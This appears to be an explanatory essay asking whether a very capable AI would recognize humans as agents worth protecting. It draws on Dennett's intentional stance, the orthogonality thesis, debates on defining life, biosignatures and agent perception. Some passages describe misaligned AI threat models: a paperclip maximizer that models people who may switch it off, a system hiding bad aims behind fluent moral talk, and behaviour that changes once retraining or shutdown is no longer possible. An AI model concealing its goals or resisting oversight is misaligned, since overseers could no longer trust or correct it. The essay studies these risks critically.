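# Would a highly capable AI recognize humans as agents worth modeling and protecting?

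## The question and the four steps it contains

AI alignment studies how to build AI systems whose goals agree with what people want. Much of its literature concerns systems far more capable than any person, which people might be unable to overpower or switch off. One hope is that such a system would be intelligent enough to see that humans are living, thinking beings with aims of their own, and would treat them accordingly. This hope combines several claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

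Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a version of this idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", which may be easier to build than one that cares about humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. He supported this with the example of human empathy for animals. He argued that people model others with the same neural circuit they use to model themselves, because this is efficient, and he thinks empathy emerges from this. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that there would eventually be trillions of AIs, and that humans would be a very small fraction of sentient beings. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

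Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants a similar result and treats caring as something people must build into AI. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reported his proposal to give AI "maternal instincts". Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* (2025) quotes him on the alternative: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

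### Four steps

Between a powerful mind and safe humans lie four steps:

1. Picking humans out. The mind has a category that humans fall under and that separates them from rocks, furniture and weather.
2. Modeling them as agents. An agent is a system whose behavior is well explained by goals it pursues and information it has.
3. Counting them as moral patients. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for their own sake in deciding what to do.
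4. Protecting them, including when protection costs something.

Here, a mind recognizes humans if it has a category for them and uses that category to make predictions or choices. A mind could do this without getting past the second step, or even the first.

People often stop partway through these steps. An engineer checking a footbridge identifies the people who will cross it but treats them as a load, with a weight per square metre and a rhythm of footsteps, and ignores their beliefs and desires. A hunter models the deer as an agent and then kills it. Treating the deer as an agent can even help the hunter. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that one can design better traps for mammals by reasoning about what the animal knows, prefers and wants to avoid. Someone may also sincerely believe that starving strangers matter for their own sake, yet send them nothing.

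Protection can also occur without the earlier steps. A museum protects a painting, though the painting has no goals to model or interests to weigh.

The painting shows why the third step needs exact wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entity has moral status when it or its interests matter morally for that entity's own sake, so that others can wrong it. Needless cruelty to a dog, for example, wrongs the dog, regardless of how it affects the owner. *Moral Status* says that a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations about how to treat it that rest on its interests. Paintings and cars have no interests, so they have no moral status, however much people prize them. The philosopher Frances Kamm, quoted in *Moral Patients* (2008), allows that a work of art can count "in its own right", which gives people a reason not to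 destroy it. But she denies that anyone can act for its sake, because it has no capacity for sentience or consciousness.

The difference matters in practice for humans. A museum can keep a painting in a dark vault for fifty years without wronging it. An AI that preserved humans as rare objects in this way would be protecting them, but few people who hope for protection have that in mind.

Being a moral patient does not guarantee protection either. In the utilitarian approach described in a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, moral standing means that a being's welfare goes into the calculation that decides what to do. The welfare of others can still outweigh it. In the case Patel raises, with trillions of sentient AIs, an AI might count every human's welfare and still decide against humans.

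### Three ways to predict a thing

Dennett's work supplies the standard vocabulary for the second step. In what he calls the physical stance, one predicts a system's behavior from its material makeup and the laws of physics, such as using a falling stone's height and the law of gravity to predict when it will land. This works for everything in principle, but it is seldom practical for complicated things. With an alarm clock, it is easier to ignore the springs or battery and assume that the clock will do what its maker designed it to do. Dennett calls this the design stance.

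When we can't work out even a thing's design, we can still use the intentional stance. We treat the thing as a rational agent and work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Then we work out what desires it ought to have, and predict that it will act to further those desires based on its beliefs.

The classic example is a chess computer. Dennett (1971) observed in *Intentional Systems* that the best chess computers of the day had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. An opponent does better to work out the best move, given the rules, the position and the aim of checkmate, and to expect the computer to make it. Dennett adds that people take this stance regardless of what the computer is made of, whether it is conscious, and whether it belongs to the community of moral agents. The player takes the second step without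 the third, crediting the machine with plans but switching it off without moral concern.

A thermostat is at the other end of the scale. We can predict what it will do by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, although, as Dennett notes in the later essay, it has no concept of heat. The same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states come to be about heat, and about this room, only as it is given more ways of sensing the room and acting on it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett instead considers what a mental description adds to a physical one. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and Bennett doubts that a physiological description would reveal anything those behaviors have in common. Saying that the animal is looking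 for food does unite them. A thermostat does one thing in one way, so saying what it wants adds little to the wiring diagram.

The stance needs a test that keeps it from applying to everything. Dennett gives the example of a lectern in a lecture room, which could be described as believing that it is at the center of the civilized world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that. With people, animals and computers, the stance yields predictions that we often have no other practical way to get.

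Dennett's definition of "agent" is not the only one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities, including representation, goal-directedness, planning and learning, each of which a system can have to some degree. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a spot on a reef to anchor scores low on this profile, but it still differs fundamentally from a grain of sand that the current carries along a similar path. Other theorists hold that any verdict on agency depends on a reference frame, meaning prior choices about where the system ends and what counts as its goal. Humans are far from borderline on either Chai and Railton's profile or Dennett's test, but a very different mind might not apply such a test.

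In a thought experiment from Dennett's 1971 essay, explorers on a distant planet find things that move about, multiply, decay and seem to react to their surroundings. However unlike humans these creatures are otherwise, if natural selection has shaped them, the explorers can work out what threatens and helps them, and ascribe beliefs and desires from there. The explorers bring only the categories of rationality, perception and action from home. By the same reasoning, a strange mind would not need human feelings or tastes to model humans as agents. This supports the second step, but it gives such a mind no reason to be kind to humans.

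### Having a concept and caring about what it refers to

A mind has a concept when it can sort cases by it and draw conclusions with it, whether or not its goals refer to that concept. A poisoner, for example, needs an accurate concept of health but doesn't want the victim to be healthy. Some AI designs use one component to predict what will happen and another to rank the outcomes. A standard example is a system whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It would need a good concept of a person to make accurate predictions, since people own the steel and may try to switch the system off, but it would rank outcomes only by the paperclips in them.

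Sutskever's argument from shared circuits has a gap at this point. An AI that models people with the machinery it uses to model itself might well predict them better, but it could still be indifferent to their pain, like a bully who knows exactly what will hurt. Human empathy is some evidence that concern comes with the modeling, but human concern could also come from evolved social desires. In the same interview, Sutskever called it "really mysterious" how evolution encodes desires of that kind, so engineers who wanted to copy the mechanism would not know what to copy.

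The general form of the point is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and final goals are those a system pursues for their own sake. Bostrom allows weak exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, starting from the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that training a very capable system does not guarantee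 any particular final goal, including human welfare. The main objection comes from moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, an AI that is a genuine moral agent has a decent chance of discovering and adopting them. Bostrom's answer to this kind of objection is that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. Intelligence would then not guarantee goodness, though some AIs might still discover moral truths. Even those AIs might not do what people hoped, since *Against Coercion* accepts that such an AI would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

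### Two kinds of very different mind

"A very different mind" can mean a model that learned from human text, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. However strange its workings, its training text used the human concept of a person in an enormous number of sentences, and it can apply that concept without a definition of life or agency. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) stresses that language models show consistently high moral understanding. One standard example of training gone wrong is an agent that collects keys and ignores the chests, and any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. The article infers that such models are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. This is reasonable up to a point, because a system that knows what its users meant is able to do it, but the system must also aim to do it. The article grants that a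 system with bad aims would have reason to hide them, so a fluent account of morality is good evidence about a model's concepts and much weaker evidence about its goals.

The phrase can also mean a mind whose categories came from somewhere else. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and Chai and Railton report that it improved as its developers removed human input. It has no concept of a person because neither game requires one. A general-purpose mind that learned without human input, for instance from physical measurements, would have to form the concept on its own.

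An intelligent alien would be in the same position, though Bostrom thinks an AI could have much less human-like motives than an alien. Evolution would probably have given the alien some concern with food, injury or offspring. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses a similar idea to object to orthogonality. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. Even if this is true, it only gives reason to expect that an evolved mind, such as a tiger's, will care about something, which need not include humans. The argument also applies less clearly to a system that never had to survive anything.

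A single system could change from one kind to the other. Developers build AI agents on top of language models and then train them further. A system that does original science might also revise its ontology (the categories it uses to describe the world), much as chemists gave up phlogiston, and the revised ontology might or might not include the category "person".

Experiments on current AI systems therefore bear directly on minds that learned from human text. They are a poor guide to minds with their own categories, since a model that classifies humans correctly may do so because of what it read. For those minds, we need to know whether anyone can find the category "living thing" or "agent" in the world without starting from human examples. Astrobiologists' attempts to define life, mathematical definitions of agency, and theories about whether different learners converge on the same concepts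 all address this question. If those attempts fail, a language model would be little affected, because it can keep using words that nobody can define, as people do. Research on how humans and animals detect agents is relevant to both kinds of mind, because it describes where the concept in the text came from and what evolution produced on one planet.

The third and fourth steps require evidence about a mind's goals, whatever kind of mind it is, and good behavior in familiar settings is limited evidence of those goals. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made a related point in a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett by jbkjr (2021). Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by "agent", but argues that a system that has been predictable as an agent so far may not remain so in circumstances nobody has observed. Judging whether it will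 requires facts about its internal workings or about how training shaped it. Similarly, an AI's treatment of people so far may not predict how it will treat them later. Its record comes from a period in which people can still retrain it or switch it off, and it is disputed whether any mind would keep protecting agents too weak to reward or threaten it.

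## Whether life can be defined or detected without relying on life on Earth

A mind that had never read human text would need its own way to distinguish humans from everything else, and "living thing" is an obvious category to try. Biologists have argued for generations about what belongs in that category. Astrobiologists, who search for life beyond Earth, face the same problem when they decide what an instrument should look for on a planet where living things may not resemble bacteria or trees.

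### NASA's working definition

The definition of life that astrobiologists quote most often is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Darwinian evolution requires individuals that reproduce, pass on their traits with small variations, and survive at different rates because of those variations. People usually credit the wording to Gerald Joyce, who studies the origin of life. In an interview for *Forming a Definition for Life* (Mullen, 2013), Joyce said that a panel of twelve advisers to NASA arrived at the definition around 1992, partly over dinner and without a vote. NASA calls the definition non-binding.

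Joyce takes "self-sustaining" to mean that a system contains all the information it needs to evolve, though it can still take in food from outside. A virus alone fails the definition because it needs the cell it infects in order to evolve, but a virus together with its host passes. RNA that evolves in a test tube also fails if the chemist supplies the proteins that copy it, because those proteins evolved somewhere else. The word "chemical" excludes computer programs that copy themselves. The panel discussed such programs but set them aside because NASA did not expect to find supercomputers on Mars.

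The mule is the standard counterexample to definitions of life that require Darwinian evolution. It is plainly alive but almost always sterile, so it cannot take part in that process. *Defining 'Life'* (Cleland and Chyba, 2002) adds a possible case, in which early cells, on Earth or elsewhere, might have fed and reproduced for a time without copying themselves exactly enough for Darwinian evolution to begin. Explorers who found such cells would be unlikely to declare them lifeless because of a definition. By contrast, Joyce's laboratory made a system of RNA enzymes that evolves and contains all the information it needs to do so. The system seems to satisfy the definition, but Joyce hesitates to call it life because it has not yet evolved any new function.

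Joyce's account of the word "capable" offers a way to answer the mule objection. He treats the population, not the individual, as the living system, since an individual may be about to die or unable to find a mate. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, also rejects the objection and treats life as a collective phenomenon. Mules come from horses and donkeys, whose populations do evolve. This may answer the objection, but it means that no individual counts as a living system, because even a fertile horse can't evolve on its own. *The essence of life* raises this problem and proposes splitting the definition in two, since evolution changes a form over many generations and never changes one individual into another kind of thing. Cleland and Chyba had already warned that a split between "life" and "living entities" needs some justification beyond protecting the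 definition.

A strange mind that sorted the world by NASA's definition of life, as Joyce reads it, might not pick out individual humans. It would find evolving populations on Earth, and each person would be part of one, much as a skin cell is part of a person.

Humans could stop counting as life under a definition that requires Darwinian evolution. In *Q&A*, Benner (2010) imagines parents who choose useful DNA sequences in advance and write them into their children's genes. Darwinian evolution has no foresight, so a species that improved itself only in this way would no longer meet the definition. Presumably nobody would conclude that the children were not alive, and Benner, a chemist who defends the definition, takes the case as a reason to start thinking about a better one.

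### Cleland and Chyba on water

Definitions of life based on metabolism or thermodynamics can include things that aren't alive. Metabolism is the chemical processing of matter and energy that keeps an organism going, but a fire also takes in fuel and gives off waste. Thermodynamic definitions, which appeal to how living things handle energy and order, have trouble excluding crystals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* says there may be thousands of competing definitions, with no sign of a coming consensus.

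Cleland and Chyba's explanation for this failure starts from a difference between two kinds of words. Some words, such as "bachelor", stand for categories that exist only because people have certain interests, and we can define these by examining how we use the word. This method doesn't work for "water". Before chemists had a theory of molecules, someone could have defined water as wet, odorless, tasteless and thirst-quenching, but other liquids might have fitted that description, and people would have disagreed about which properties were essential. Arguing about the word could not have settled the disagreement. Molecular theory settled it by identifying water as H2O, which also explains why ice and steam are the same substance.

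On this account, biologists today are like people who tried to define water before chemistry. They recognize life by features such as growth and reproduction but have no theory of what underlies them. They also have only one example, because all known organisms on Earth share a common ancestry and much of their biochemistry. A feature they all have may therefore be essential to life or an accident of history. For instance, their proteins use the same set of twenty amino acids, but that doesn't tell us whether life elsewhere would. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder quotes Cleland and Chyba's view that without living things of a separate origin, a general theory is "difficult and perhaps ultimately impossible to formulate".

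They accept that there may never be such a theory. Life may not be a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists independently of how people classify things. In that case, its definition will always be a choice about language.

Benner accepts that a definition needs a theory behind it, but thinks that NASA's definition already has one. Scientists who use it are saying they believe that anything with the attributes of life would be chemical and would have come about by Darwinian evolution. Benner admits that this belief rests on Earth life alone. He also says that explorers who met talking beings of pure energy would "instantly revise" the definition to include them. But the explorers would have to recognize the beings as alive before revising the definition, so it seems the definition is not how they tell what is alive.

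*Thoughts on Benner's "Life, the Universe, and the Scientific Method"* (2022), a reply on the website Primordial Scoop, goes further and argues that even chemistry lacks a strict definition of water. What we call water is mostly, but not entirely, H2O molecules. Chemical theory explains why water behaves as it does without listing conditions that all samples of water, and nothing else, meet. If that is right, a successful theory of life might also leave us without a strict definition of life, and scientists would have little reason to mind.

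### Machery's case for giving up

Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that defining life is either impossible or pointless, depending on the concept of life in question.

Psychologists have mostly abandoned the idea that everyday concepts, such as the concept of life, are definitions stored in the head. If "murder" were stored as "kill" plus "intentionally" and some further conditions, people should take longer to process it than "kill", but experiments found no difference in speed. People also classify typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which is hard to explain if they check the same list of conditions each time. According to the leading theories, people compare a new case with a typical example or with particular examples they remember, or look for the best explanation of its features. None of these methods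 requires all living things to share a feature.

Machery grants that scientists could define a scientific concept of life, but expects different sciences to define it differently. Researchers on the origin of life want a permissive definition that covers the simplest possible systems. Researchers who build artificial life in computers need a demanding one, or critics will say that their creations only meet a weak standard. A definition based on evolution suits a laboratory where chemists can watch molecules evolve, but is much less useful for a lander with a few weeks to work on Mars. Machery sees no way to determine which of these definitions captures what life really is.

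In *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?*, Beisbart and Reuter report four studies of the everyday concept of life among English speakers. When they asked 102 people for features of living things, growth was the most frequent answer, at 47%, and only about a tenth mentioned cells or material. But when they asked another group what percentage of living species have each feature, about two-thirds said that all living species consist of cells, and fewer said the same of growth or nutrition. Beisbart and Reuter conclude that people think of life somewhat as they think of water, as having both visible signs and a hidden makeup.

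Their last study tested whether people treat any feature as strictly necessary for life. Participants read that scientists had found or produced an entity that lacked one of three things: cells, reproduction or nutrition. On average, they agreed that the entity was alive when it did not reproduce or did not feed. When it had no cells, 52% were still inclined to call it alive and 36% were inclined not to. So Machery seems to be right that no short list captures the everyday concept, although the concept is more orderly than his argument might suggest. The researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited for the last three studies, which weakens the samples. One of their checks removed anyone who thought that more than a tenth of living species can do complex mathematics. With everyone included, the share who thought that all living species consist of cells fell to about half.

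Other philosophers reply that Machery and Cleland ask too much of a definition. Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, see definitions of life as tools with different uses in different kinds of research. Schoenmakers (2023), in *Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life*, surveys and defends several views of this kind. One example of such a tool is a definition for astronomers who study distant planets, which mentions the gases that carbon-based life would produce because telescopes can measure them. Critics object that we will never learn what life is from a collection of tools. Schoenmakers answers that biologists have explained a great deal about living things without a unified theory.

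This seems a good defense of what scientists do, but it gives less reason to hope that a different mind would share our category. A tool's usefulness depends on its user's purposes, and an AI with other purposes might have no use for any of the definitions that biologists have found helpful.

### What 68 experts wrote

Experts may disagree less about what life is than they appear to, if they are describing the same thing in different words. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this disagreement with language models. The team asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life, or to argue against defining it, in about three sentences, and collected 68 answers. Three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) then rated every pair of answers on a scale from −1 (incompatible frameworks) to 1 (full agreement). Each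 model rated each pair six times, counting both orders, and the team averaged the 18 ratings for each pair.

A clustering program started with each answer in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The team stopped when further merging would have combined substantially different ideas, which left eight clusters. Claude wrote the summaries and names.

| Cluster | Experts | Central idea |
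| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive Autonomy | 24 | A system that maintains itself, processes information and pursues goals |
| Dissipative Self-Organizing Systems | 21 | A process that keeps itself organized by using energy |
| Self-Replicating Thermodynamic Systems | 8 | A physical system that reproduces and stays out of equilibrium |
| Self-Sustaining Dynamic Patterns | 4 | A pattern that keeps recreating the conditions for its own existence |
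| Pragmatic Definitional Skepticism | 4 | A label whose definition should serve a particular research purpose |
| Informational Self-Replication | 3 | Information that copies itself |
| Dynamic Relational Process | 2 | Movement and exchange that depend on others already alive |
| Perceptual Categorization | 2 | A distinction that comes from the observer |

The two largest clusters overlap and hold 66% of the answers. Bender and colleagues interpret this as an emerging consensus around systems that organize themselves, handle information and pursue goals. That is probably too strong, because they chose the experts by hand and say that the group does not represent any field. The three models also disagreed about the grouping. Working separately, they found between 7 and 11 clusters, and all three agreed on whether to group two answers together for only 54% of pairs.

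A supplement to the version of the study later published in the journal *Biological Theory* gives some idea of how far to trust the summaries. Bender and colleagues print Llama's analysis of a cluster with three members, and the analysis refers to "both definitions" throughout, as if there were only two. Some of the contributors continued the argument by email, and Kofman, Adami and colleagues (2026) published the exchange in *Defining Life*.

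The models compared the definitions' wording and ideas, but did not check whether the definitions would classify objects the same way, which is what matters for recognition. Two experts could disagree entirely about why a dog is alive and still agree that it is. Most of the definitions in the supplement plainly cover humans, whether they are based on a self-maintaining network of processes, problem-solving matter, or living cells and what they construct.

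Chris Fields wrote that to be alive is to be "considered alive by systems that consider themselves alive". If an AI considered itself alive but did not consider humans alive, this definition would give humans no independent fact to appeal to. Only one other expert was in the same cluster as Fields.

### Viking and Galileo

Every search for life relies on some idea of what life is, because instruments have to look for something in particular. NASA landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars in 1976 to look for microbes. In the Labeled Release experiment, a lander moistened soil with nutrients that contained radioactive carbon and checked whether radioactive gas came off, as it would if microbes ate the nutrients. Gas came off at both landing sites. When the lander heated the soil beforehand to about 160°C, which should kill microbes, the response disappeared. Cleland and Chyba quote the head of the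 biology team, who wrote in 1978 that on its own this result would almost certainly have been accepted as presumptive evidence of biology.

Another Viking instrument heated soil to as much as 500°C and searched the vapor for organic molecules, the carbon compounds that make up all known life. It found none from Mars, and most scientists decided that oxidizing chemicals in the soil had produced the gas. The instrument wasn't designed to test for life, but it became a test that defined life as requiring organics. It turned out to be a poor one. Cleland and Chyba report later work which found that the instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells in each gram of soil. In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found perchlorate on Mars, a salt that destroys organic molecules when heated, so the Viking instrument may have destroyed organics in the soil before it could detect them.

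Most scientists still favor a chemical explanation for the gas released in the Viking landers' experiments on Mars. But the Viking team had used two criteria for life, what it does and what it is made of, and had no theory for choosing between them when the results conflicted. Both criteria were also based on life on Earth. For example, the landers tested for Martian microbes by adding nutrients suited to Earth microbes.

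In December 1990 the Galileo spacecraft passed within about 1,000 kilometers of Earth to pick up speed on its way to Jupiter. The flyby gave scientists a chance to test a search for life on a planet they knew had life. Carl Sagan and colleagues used Galileo's instruments to see whether they could detect life on Earth while assuming as little as possible about it, and published the results in *Nature* in 1993.

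Galileo measured a great deal of oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, together with methane. The two gases react, and at equilibrium almost no methane would remain in so much oxygen, so something had to be constantly replacing the methane. Large areas of land also absorbed red light strongly but reflected light of slightly longer wavelengths, and no common rock or soil would explain such a sharp change. The absorption came from chlorophyll, the green pigment in plants. Sagan's team concluded that these observations together strongly suggested life, which they treated as a hypothesis to consider only after other explanations had failed.

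The Galileo spacecraft found evidence of intelligence on Earth in narrow-band, pulsed radio signals, which natural sources do not seem to produce. Its sharpest pictures, of Australia and Antarctica, showed details as small as a kilometer or two but no clear sign of a civilization.

Galileo's flyby gives mixed evidence on whether an outsider would find us. It found life on Earth without looking for DNA or cells, but the oxygen came from plants and microbes, much of the methane from microbes, and the pigment from plants. If a spacecraft with the same instruments had flown past in 1890, it would have found all three but no radio signals, even though about 1.5 billion people lived on the planet. An observer could infer from the radio signals in 1990 that somebody had built transmitters, but would learn almost nothing about who the builders were or whether they were still alive.

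The scientists had also studied oxygen, methane and chlorophyll on Earth before they looked for them from space, so Galileo was a harder test of the instruments than of anyone's ability to recognize life for the first time.

### Signs that assume no Earth chemistry

Partly for this reason, some astrobiologists look for agnostic biosignatures, which are signs of life that don't assume Earth's chemistry. Benner's proposal is partly agnostic. A genetic molecule must be able to change the information it carries without changing its overall behavior, or the first mutation might ruin it. Proteins don't do this reliably. In sickle cell anemia, a change to one amino acid makes a soluble protein clump together. DNA keeps behaving much the same way when its sequence changes, because the repeating electric charge along its backbone dominates its behavior. Benner and his colleagues argue that any genetic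 molecule that works in water would need a repeating charge like this.

A lander could look for such molecules without expecting DNA or waiting years to see whether something evolved. This answers a practical objection to the Darwinian definition that Cleland and Chyba report, but not their deeper objection, because the search still assumes that life must evolve in Darwin's way. Cleland (2012), in *Life without definitions*, would rather look for unfamiliar examples without using any definition or theory as a guide.

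Assembly theory, developed mainly by the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker, tries to assume less about life. In *Life doesn't have to be biological*, Walker says it is a mistake to understand life as a biological organism that takes part in evolution. The theory assigns each object an assembly index, which is the smallest number of steps needed to build it from basic parts when anything built along the way can be reused.

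Words make a convenient example. To build ABRACADABRA from single letters, one can proceed as follows:

1. Join A and B to make AB.
2. Add R to make ABR.
3. Add A to make ABRA.
4. Add C to make ABRAC.
5. Add A to make ABRACA.
6. Add D to make ABRACAD.
7. Add the ABRA from step 3 to make ABRACADABRA.

That is seven joins. Without reuse, an eleven-letter word takes ten, because each join adds one letter. A random eleven-letter string usually has little to reuse, so its index would be near ten. Chance can easily produce some long string with a high index, but it is much less likely to produce the same one repeatedly, so the theory also includes the number of copies. A single complicated molecule might be an accident, but many identical ones suggest that some process keeps making them.

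In 2023 Cronin, Walker and colleagues combined the two ideas in a formula for the total assembly of a collection of objects:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of object type i, nᵢ is its number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. The exponential makes complicated objects count far more than simple ones. An object with only one copy contributes nothing, because nᵢ − 1 is zero.

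For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. Cronin's group estimated the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks a molecule apart and measures the fragments. Molecules with a higher index tend to produce more kinds of fragment. In 2021 the group tested samples that included bacteria, yeast, beer, minerals and an extract of the Murchison meteorite. NASA supplied the extract without telling the group what it was. Only samples that came from living things produced molecules with an index above about 15. The group proposed this value as a threshold for detecting life, because a molecule above it would be very unlikely to form in detectable amounts without life or something that life had made.

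Critics have attacked both the theory and the threshold. Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that the assembly index measures nearly the same thing as ordinary data compression, which also relies on reusing repeated pieces. They report that older measures separate the living samples from the others just as well. Cronin, Walker and colleagues reply that the index is mathematically different from these measures and refers to physical steps that an instrument can test. This dispute may not matter much for detecting life, since the index could work even if it isn't original.

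The threshold is a more serious matter. Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated in 2024 that some clusters of atoms in minerals have indexes well above 15, with no life involved. Walker and colleagues replied that a calculated index does not count against the threshold, and that critics would have to measure such molecules in the same way as the original samples. That is a fair request, and until someone does this, the mineral clusters cast doubt on the threshold without refuting it. But while anyone can calculate the assembly index without assuming anything about Earth life, the threshold of 15 came from samples that people on Earth had already sorted into living and lifeless.

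Machine learning methods for detecting life also rely on life on Earth. In 2023, James Cleaves, Hazen and colleagues trained a program on chemical measurements of 134 carbon-rich samples, which people had labeled by whether they came from living things or their remains. The program told the two groups apart about 90% of the time without being given a definition of life.

### The leading claims in 2026

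So far nobody has used any of these methods to find life elsewhere. The leading claim from Mars concerns a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in 2024. In September 2025 the rover's scientists reported that it contains organic carbon and small spots rich in iron, phosphorus and sulfur, probably in minerals that microbes on Earth often produce when they feed on organic matter. Chemical reactions without life can produce the same minerals, usually at higher temperatures, and the rock shows no clear sign of heating. The scientists call this a potential biosignature. To investigate further they need to test the sample in laboratories on Earth, but it is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund the existing plan for bringing it back.

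The best-known possible sign of life on a planet outside the solar system is disputed. In April 2025 Nikku Madhusudhan and colleagues at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, or a closely related gas, on K2-18b, a planet about 124 light-years away. On Earth, dimethyl sulfide comes mainly from marine microbes. Several other teams reanalyzed the observations and found no statistically convincing evidence of either gas. Even a firm detection would not settle whether K2-18b has life, because scientists have also found dimethyl sulfide in a comet, where it apparently formed without life.

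Both claims depend on comparisons with Earth organisms. The University of Arizona's *Astrobiologists Still Need A Viable Definition Of Life* reports that Daniel Apai, an astrobiologist there, and his colleagues think a universally valid definition of life is still missing, and with it a universal account of where life could exist. However, a definition would not settle what made the spots in the Martian rock. Scientists would agree that any microbes they found were alive, but they would still need to find out how the spots formed.

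### From a missing definition to a failure of recognition

People apply most of their concepts without being able to define them, so experts' failure to define life doesn't show that a very different mind would fail to recognize humans as living things. Philosophers have failed to define "painting", to use Machery's example, yet museum visitors know which objects are the paintings. Machery wants scientists to stop defining life, but he is confident that any scientific definition would include dogs, birds, insects and plants and exclude rocks and cars. Beisbart and Reuter used humans as one of their clear examples of a living thing and viruses as one of their doubtful ones.

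The disputes about definitions nearly all concern such doubtful cases. Daniel McShea, one of the experts in *What Lives?*, expects life to be a matter of degree along many dimensions. Earthworms would be very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes only a little, and rocks negligibly. Such a scale has no dividing line between life and nonlife, but humans would be far from anywhere one might draw one. The program that Cleaves and Hazen trained also shows that a machine can sort most cases correctly without a definition.

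The failure of definitions removes one reason for confidence that an AI would recognize humans as alive. If biologists had a theory of life as good as the chemists' theory of water, we could expect another intelligent observer to discover it and find that humans are alive, just as alien chemists would find that the sea is mostly H2O. Without such a theory, we can't predict that a mind starting from physical measurements would arrive at our category. It might have several narrower ones, for things that copy themselves or for things that use energy to stay organized. It's hard to say whether it would also have a single category for everything we call alive, but this may not matter for humans, since they would fall under most of the narrower ones.

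A more serious difficulty is that the category could include humans without identifying any individual human. Joyce's living system is a population, and Galileo detected the combined effect of an enormous number of plants and microbes on the atmosphere. Assembly theory requires many copies of the same molecule. If its formula were applied to whole people, each person would count as a single copy, because no two people are identical, and would add nothing to the total. The theory's molecular test would give a positive result for a glass of beer as well as for a human.

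Recognizing life on Earth might not lead an AI to protect people. If an AI recognized life as the Galileo spacecraft did, and wanted to preserve what it had recognized, it could keep the oxygen, the methane and the forests and lose every human being with little change in its instrument readings. An AI that used Joyce's definition might do better, since it could try to keep the human population going. But the definition would give it no reason to care which people were in that population, or to notice the death of someone who already had children. This problem arises before the question of whether being alive gives something moral standing, because what the AI had recognized would not be a person.

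Some of these limits come from distance. Galileo passed Earth once, with instruments chosen for Jupiter. An AI on Earth would have cameras, microphones, medical records and conversations with people. Benner's explorers were ready to throw out their definition as soon as the aliens spoke, and an AI that dealt with humans every day would have at least as much evidence. The poor view from space is therefore little guide to what such an AI could find out. It is more relevant to an AI that monitors the planet through a few summary measurements, which is a realistic use and could leave individuals out even if the system were very capable.

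Definitions in the Cognitive Autonomy cluster handle individuals better. Francis Heylighen, for example, defines life as a network of processes that acts to preserve itself when conditions change. A person, a mule and a child with edited genes all fit this definition, since it doesn't require them to have descendants or evolve. But the definition depends on what they are trying to do, so an observer using it would have to distinguish a system that acts for a goal from one that merely reacts, without already knowing what people and animals are like.

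## How people and animals tell agents from objects

People tell agents from objects constantly and with little effort, sometimes from motion alone. Human and animal perception is the only method of detecting agents that has long worked outside the laboratory. To find out which cues it relies on, psychologists use moving shapes that have no faces, bodies or voices. Some of the remaining cues might help any observer, while others might help only an animal that lives among other animals.

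### Heider and Simmel's film

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people and in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, two men fight over a woman, and she escapes with the weaker man.

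Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 viewers to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar. A third group of 44 saw the film in reverse. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The reversed film contains the same shapes and paths, so the order of events must partly explain why viewers of the original agreed.

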